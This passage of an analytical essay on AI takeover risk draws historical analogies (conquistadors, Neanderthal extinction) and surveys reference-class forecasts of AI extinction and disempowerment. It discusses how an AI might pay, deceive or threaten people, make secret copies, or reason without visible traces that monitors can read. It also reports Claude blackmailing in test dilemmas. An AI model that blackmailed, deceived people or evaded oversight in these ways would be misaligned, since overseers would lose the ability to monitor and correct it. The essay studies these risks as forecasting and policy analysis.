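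0.91^10 ≈ 0.39

The electricity would fail long before that, because power grids need constant human attention. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. For now, this dependence is one of the best reasons not to expect a sudden extinction, at least from an AI that understands it and wants to keep existing.

An AI's dependence on people would protect them much less against subjugation than against extinction. Pizarro depended on Andean farmers and porters, and he reached Cuzco because enough of them supplied him. An AI would likewise need the cooperation of some people, whom it could pay, deceive or threaten. Everyone else would have to persuade those people to stop helping it.

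Automation would make that harder well before machines could do everything. If the industries that supply AI needed a million workers, an AI would have to keep a million people on its side. If robots reduced the number to 10,000, it could treat those people very well and ignore everyone else. The last jobs might take a long time to automate, since robots need factories, mines and spare parts of their own, and unusual repairs are difficult. An AI would be fully independent of people only when machines could make and repair all the equipment these industries use, including the machines that make chips.

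People can also come to depend on AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and with systems far less capable than a superintelligence. If a city's food distributors relied on an AI to plan every delivery and no longer employed anyone who could do it by hand, a fault could leave shops empty even though the AI had no goals of its own. The distributors would also hesitate to switch off a misbehaving system, so the ability to turn AI off protects people less as they come to rely on it.

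### Speed, copies and position

*Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals shared Europe for about 5,000 years, or 200 human generations. If developers released a new version of an AI every three months, 200 versions would take 50 years. At one version a day, which might be possible if AI systems did the development, 200 versions would take less than seven months. Hendrycks imagines millions of AI generations within a human lifetime.

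Such speed is dangerous mainly because people need time to respond. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop in which someone notices what is happening, decides what to do and acts. If a new version of an AI came out every three months, a parliament that took two years to pass a law would face an AI eight versions newer than the one it had debated. With a new version every day, the AI would be about 700 versions newer.

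The ability to copy AI models has advantages both for the AI and for the people trying to control it. Each conquistador had to grow up, learn to fight and survive an Atlantic crossing, while a developer can run a trained model on as many computers as it has. The copies might also work together better than the Spaniards, whose leaders fought a civil war over Peru. But identical copies share faults, and a developer that discovers a fault can correct or withdraw every copy on its own computers at once. It cannot do this with models that other people have downloaded, or with copies an AI has made in secret.

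People on the coast could see an invader's ships arriving, whereas more than a billion people already use AI systems. Many companies let these systems read correspondence and write software. In this way AI resembles Cortés's interpreter, Malintzin, more than Cortés himself. She was an enslaved woman who spoke Nahuatl and Maya. According to Spanish accounts, a woman in the city of Cholula trusted her enough to reveal a planned attack, and Malintzin told Cortés. People also confide in AI systems, so an AI that turned against them could start with information that an invader would need years to collect.

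The best place to look for early signs of hostility in an AI is probably the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Developers can read it, an advantage the Inca did not have with Pizarro. But Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers are therefore trying to read models' internal activity directly, which no commander has been able to do with an enemy.

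People have also had far more warning about AI than Atahualpa had about the Spanish, which lowers the risk if they act on it. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will put profits first, and a warning helps little if the people who hear it expect a competitor to go ahead anyway.

Warnings about AI may do some harm because AI systems learn from them, though that is a poor reason to stop warning people. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude behaved badly in their test dilemmas partly because it had learned from science fiction how an AI is expected to act in a dramatic story. When they trained it on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. What people write about AI can therefore affect how it behaves, whereas the Incas' beliefs about the Spaniards could not have changed what the Spaniards wanted.

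### How a comparison steers policy

Comparisons can influence laws as well as opinions. In a 2023 review called *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas listed 55 analogies for AI and described how they affect technology at every stage, from what engineers try to build to how judges decide cases. In an older example, the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition until 1996, so a programmer who published it abroad could face the same rules as an arms dealer. Comparing encryption to a lock for private letters would have suggested different rules.

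Two American judges have disagreed about whether the speed and scale of AI make comparing it with a child irrelevant. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup wrote that the complaint of authors suing Anthropic for training its models on their books was no different from objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a schoolchild cannot help one person produce countless competing books. Both companies won on the question of training, but Chhabria warned that such copying would be illegal in many other cases.

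The strength of a metaphor's effect on ordinary readers is less certain. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report about crime in an imaginary city. About three-quarters of those who read that crime was a beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with just over half of those who read that it was a virus. More of the second group wanted social reforms. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 and found no such effect. A single word may therefore have little effect, although an analogy that people hear for years could have more.

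The two analogies suggest different policies. If AI is a rival species, the obvious policy is not to create it, or to keep it contained. If it is an invading army, a government may want a stronger army of its own and rush to build more powerful AI before its rivals do, which could create the danger it fears. Neither analogy helps much in deciding how companies should train and test their models, because the Spanish conquerors were not trained to treat the Incas well.

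The comparison with domesticated animals raises the question of when developers should be liable for harm their AI causes, and the law already has rules for animals. Under traditional English and American law, the owner of a tiger pays for any injury it causes, even if the owner was careful. The owner of a dog usually pays only if the owner was careless or knew the dog was dangerous. Treating AI like a tiger would give developers a strong reason to hold back a model they did not fully understand. Treating it like a dog could reward developers for not investigating a model's dangers, unless the law also required thorough tests.

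## Turning the precedents into probabilities

The cases of the Neanderthals and the Incas show that one population can displace another, but not how often this happens. To estimate a probability from precedents, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the future one to give a starting estimate. Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) defines reference class forecasting as working out how likely an event is from how often similar events occurred in similar situations. An insurer does this when it prices a new driver's policy from the accident rate of similar drivers.

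The method can work very well. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline, so their own history was a better guide than their plans. Forecasters call an estimate based on similar past cases the outside view, and reasoning from the details of a case the inside view.

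A vivid story is not a frequency. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, argues that stories predict badly because most are too specific to be probable. Suppose a story about an AI takeover has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

Adding another detail would make the story easier to imagine but less likely. An AI might also take over in some other way, so 26% is not the probability of a takeover. To estimate that probability, a forecaster would need to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, which Miller's catalogue, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, does not do.

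### Freitas-Groff's estimates

An early attempt at such a count was that of the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), estimated the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across the board. He believed that nobody had tried this before and called his work "a rough, non-academic exercise". His estimates of the chance of extinction in the first fifty years after such an AI arrives were:

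| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A far more intelligent species appears | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Inventions that could have seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems so far | 0–0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Products with serious defects | 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

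The average given for AI systems is higher than the maximum, so the figures contain a mistake. The maximum of 0.10% seems to cover ten years instead of fifty.

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the class of intelligent species. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) and 67% of megafauna genera (groups of related species) died out after humans reached them, between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. The 67% figure is the top of his range. He also projected that 15.9% of today's mammal species would be extinct within a century. On islands, each mammal predator that people introduced raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters had no effect, so the bottom of his range is zero.

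The megafauna figure combines very different regions. Losses were 62–80% in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, but 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside humans or their relatives. An AI that developed quickly would be more like the sudden arrivals. Climate change also contributed to the losses, so these percentages overstate the human effect.

Freitas-Groff then allowed for the possibility that humans are a special case. There are eight species of great ape, including humans, and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing 50% by eight gives 6.25% for an average great ape, and dividing it by about 450 gives 0.11% for an average primate. He also accounted for time, because humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions. He gave equal weight to the possibility that an AI moves no faster than a biological species,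 and so would wipe out nobody in fifty years, and the possibility that it speeds up the process in line with its computing power.

The division by eight is hard to justify if the question is what happens when something surpasses every existing species in intelligence, because gorillas never did that. But without the division, the forecast depends on a single species, humans, which is a very small sample.

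### Why the choice of average matters

The arithmetic mean of the three megafauna estimates is

(50% + 6.25% + 0.11%)/3 ≈ 18.8%

Freitas-Groff's geometric mean uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. It multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

(1 × 0.0667 × 0.00111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.042

These odds are equivalent to a probability of about 4%. If the smallest estimate were ten times smaller, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, because large estimates dominate it, but the geometric mean would fall to 1.9%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest figure.

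The arithmetic mean of all his estimates for intelligent species is 6.69%, about thirteen times the geometric mean of 0.524%. Both means use the same estimates, so the difference comes only from the method of averaging. A more detailed part of the study gives an arithmetic mean of 8.24% and a geometric mean of 0.907% for the same class, a ninefold difference.

The arithmetic mean is easier to defend here, because if a forecaster thinks each of three figures has a one-third chance of being the right one for AI, the overall probability is their arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is better suited to combining several people's estimates of the same quantity. But the arithmetic mean still depends on which figures go into it and how much weight each gets, and Freitas-Groff chose both partly by intuition.

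Across all his classes, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% and 4%.

### Why control comes out likelier than extinction

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of people's current resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. The study uses land use to measure what humans have taken from other species. People use about half of the land, but most species that have lost habitat to them still exist. Taking control of a species' resources does not require any deaths, whereas extinction requires every member to die.

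Yet for the class of intelligent species, the arithmetic mean for control is 5.99%, slightly below the 6.69% for extinction. This is partly because Freitas-Groff again divided the human figures among apes and primates. The high figures for control come from his other classes. Governments and companies hold a large share of the world's wealth, past inventions have transformed societies without killing everyone, and he projected that automation could do much of the economy's work.

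These figures also estimate a share of resources, not the probability of an AI takeover. In a discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff explained that AI could control resources in this sense while people still decided what it did with them. For example, AI would control a company's warehouses in this sense if it ran them on the owners' instructions. He roughly guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future. That is closer to an estimate of disempowerment, but he chose a figure between his results for extinction and control rather than counting cases.

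### What to count

The answer can change completely with the choice of cases. Scott Alexander shows this in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* with two base rates that he does not endorse, 0% and 100%. They appear here with two of Freitas-Groff's counts:

| What to count | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since farming began | None of about 100 killed everyone | 0% |
| Species in the genus *Homo* | *Homo sapiens* may have wiped out 1 of about 18 | 6% |
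| Megafauna species after humans arrived | About half died out | 50% |
| Human ancestors with a more intelligent successor | All of about 12 disappeared | 100% |

The last count includes species that evolved into another, as if their successors had wiped them out. Freitas-Groff excluded such cases and did not count interbreeding as extinction. His one case out of 18 is the Neanderthals, which gives a rate of 6%. If they count as absorbed, the rate falls to zero. If *Homo sapiens* also wiped out *Homo floresiensis*, the rate rises to 11%. The DNA of late Neanderthals supports counting them as extinct, but it does not show that *Homo sapiens* was the cause.

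Eighteen species is also too high a total for calculating the extinction rate, because many died out before *Homo sapiens* could have met them. If only five were still alive when *Homo sapiens* spread, one extinction would give a rate of 20%. Freitas-Groff considered the evidence too unclear to include this count in his results, but it led him to give more weight to the class of intelligent species.

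The success rate of human conquests depends on whether we count campaigns or societies. The Montejos made three attempts to conquer northern Yucatán, and the first two failed, so their success rate was one in three by campaign but one in one by society. With a one-in-three chance each time, an attacker that can try three times has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate per society is therefore more relevant if an AI could try again after failing, and the rate per campaign if people would shut it down.

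Inventions present the same problem. No invention has caused human extinction, but Freitas-Groff did not want a short run of luck to imply that the risk was zero. With k catastrophes among n inventions, he estimated the risk as

(k + 0.5)/(n + 1)

With no catastrophes among ten broad kinds of threatening invention, this gives 4.5%. Counting about 90 separate inventions instead gives 0.5%. Dividing the same history into more pieces makes the next invention look about eight times safer.

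Freitas-Groff considered adding Indigenous peoples who had disappeared, but left them out because much of their disappearance was absorption. That is consistent with his definition of extinction, but he also left conquered peoples out of his estimates of control, so the study does not estimate how often a stronger society subjugates a weaker one.

### Missing failures and surviving witnesses

Failed Spanish expeditions outnumbered successful ones, but successful conquests are easier to remember. Suppose 10 of 40 expeditions succeeded, and historians know about all the successes but only a third of the failures. They would count 10 successes and 10 failures and estimate a success rate of 50%, when the true rate was 25%.

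The prehistoric record has the same bias. Archaeologists have long known that *Homo sapiens* spread across Europe, but only ancient DNA revealed the much earlier migrants who were absorbed into the Neanderthal population. There may have been other failed migrations that left no trace.

The surviving side also writes most of the record, which affects how people classify the cases. A forecaster who relied on Spanish accounts of the march to Cuzco, for example, would miss the thousands of other people who took part. People may also decide which side was "more capable" after learning who won, which makes it true by definition that the more capable side wins. Hernando de Soto's failure in Florida, for example, is rarely listed among the cases of more capable newcomers.

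Anyone counting past human extinctions will find none, whether the risk was high or low, because extinction would leave no one to count. Humanity's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Freitas-Groff notes that this matters most for natural dangers that people have faced for a very long time, and less for recent ones such as nuclear weapons, which have had little time to cause extinction.

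### The dispute over the outside view

Yudkowsky objected to people using the outside view to end an argument. The outside view works for predicting when a student will finish an essay, because the new essay resembles earlier ones as closely as they resemble each other, and similar causes are at work each time. He did not think self-improving AI met these conditions.

Without such a barrel, people can play what Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis", each choosing a class that supports their view. One online commenter had grouped rapid AI progress with other beliefs in a coming new world, all of which had supposedly proved false. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the beginnings of farming and industry, and predicted that the economy might start doubling every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life, but he preferred to reason about causes, even if this gave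 only vague predictions.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion and that the two views differ only in degree. Both simplify the world, he argued, so they should be judged by how well their proponents' simplifications have worked before. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky, since reasoning about the causes of an AI takeover has no track record either. But it does not show that the history of farming is a good guide to AI.

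Freitas-Groff agreed that reference classes should start a discussion rather than settle it. He found the complaint about tennis informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and comparing them shows what a forecaster has to believe to reach a given estimate. For example, anyone who puts the probability of extinction well above 50% has to rely mainly on what humans did to megafauna or on arguments from outside the reference classes.

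This is a good defence of making the comparison, but new evidence doesn't settle the argument over averages, because the starting figure still matters a great deal. Suppose someone finds evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. That evidence would raise a starting probability of 4% to about 17%, but it would raise one of 0.03% to only 0.15%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Yudkowsky in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that AI extinction has no usable reference class, and that animal extinctions are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They are right about whether anyone will build it, which Freitas-Groff's calculation mostly assumes. But they go too far about losing control. What humans did to other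 animals is some evidence that a more capable species can destroy others without meaning to, though those animals had no part in designing humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record would help. They imagine two forecasters who are identical except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence which was better. A record of predicting elections therefore cannot show whether someone's 1% estimate for extinction should have been one in a million.

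### Rates of past catastrophe

Steinhardt used a different reference class, events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. He found 17 of them: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Missing records are probably one reason he found only six earlier ones.

Among these events, one that kills ten times as many people is about a tenth as common. By this pattern, a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity has about a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or 5% over the next 25 years. Extending the pattern to human extinction would give a 0.5% chance over the same period, but no past event supports extending it that far. The last survivors would be much harder to kill than the first victims because they would be scattered and on their guard.

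Steinhardt thought AI would add another 10 percentage points to the 5%. None of the technologies in his data had directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, so being a new technology was not enough to put AI far above the base rate. He based his estimate on what past causes had in common rather than on a count. Pathogens and invasive species copy themselves and meet victims who have not adapted to them, while armies coordinate large groups to seize resources. AI could do all of this. His approach combines the outside and inside views, and readers can check his reasons more easily than the 10-point estimate.

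His ten-year limit also excludes slow losses. The century-long population collapse in the Americas could not count as one event, although individual epidemics within it could. A gradual loss of human control to AI could not count either, particularly if nobody died. A low rate of sudden catastrophes should therefore do little to reassure someone worried about disempowerment.

### Estimates since 2025

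More recent estimates depend mostly on judgement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no historical precedent or close analogy from which to calculate p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, so it uses experts' guesses, which range from 0% to almost 100%. Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, "doom" means extinction to some people and includes the collapse of civilisation for others.

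Past rates of AI progress have been a poor guide too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on two difficult tests. They greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it even more. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that ordinary base rates may stop applying as AI changes the conditions that produced them. That is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, since faster progress could also improve people's defences.

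In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 AI models to a question about human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. But the models were trained on much of the same human writing, including people's published estimates, so their agreement is far weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasts.
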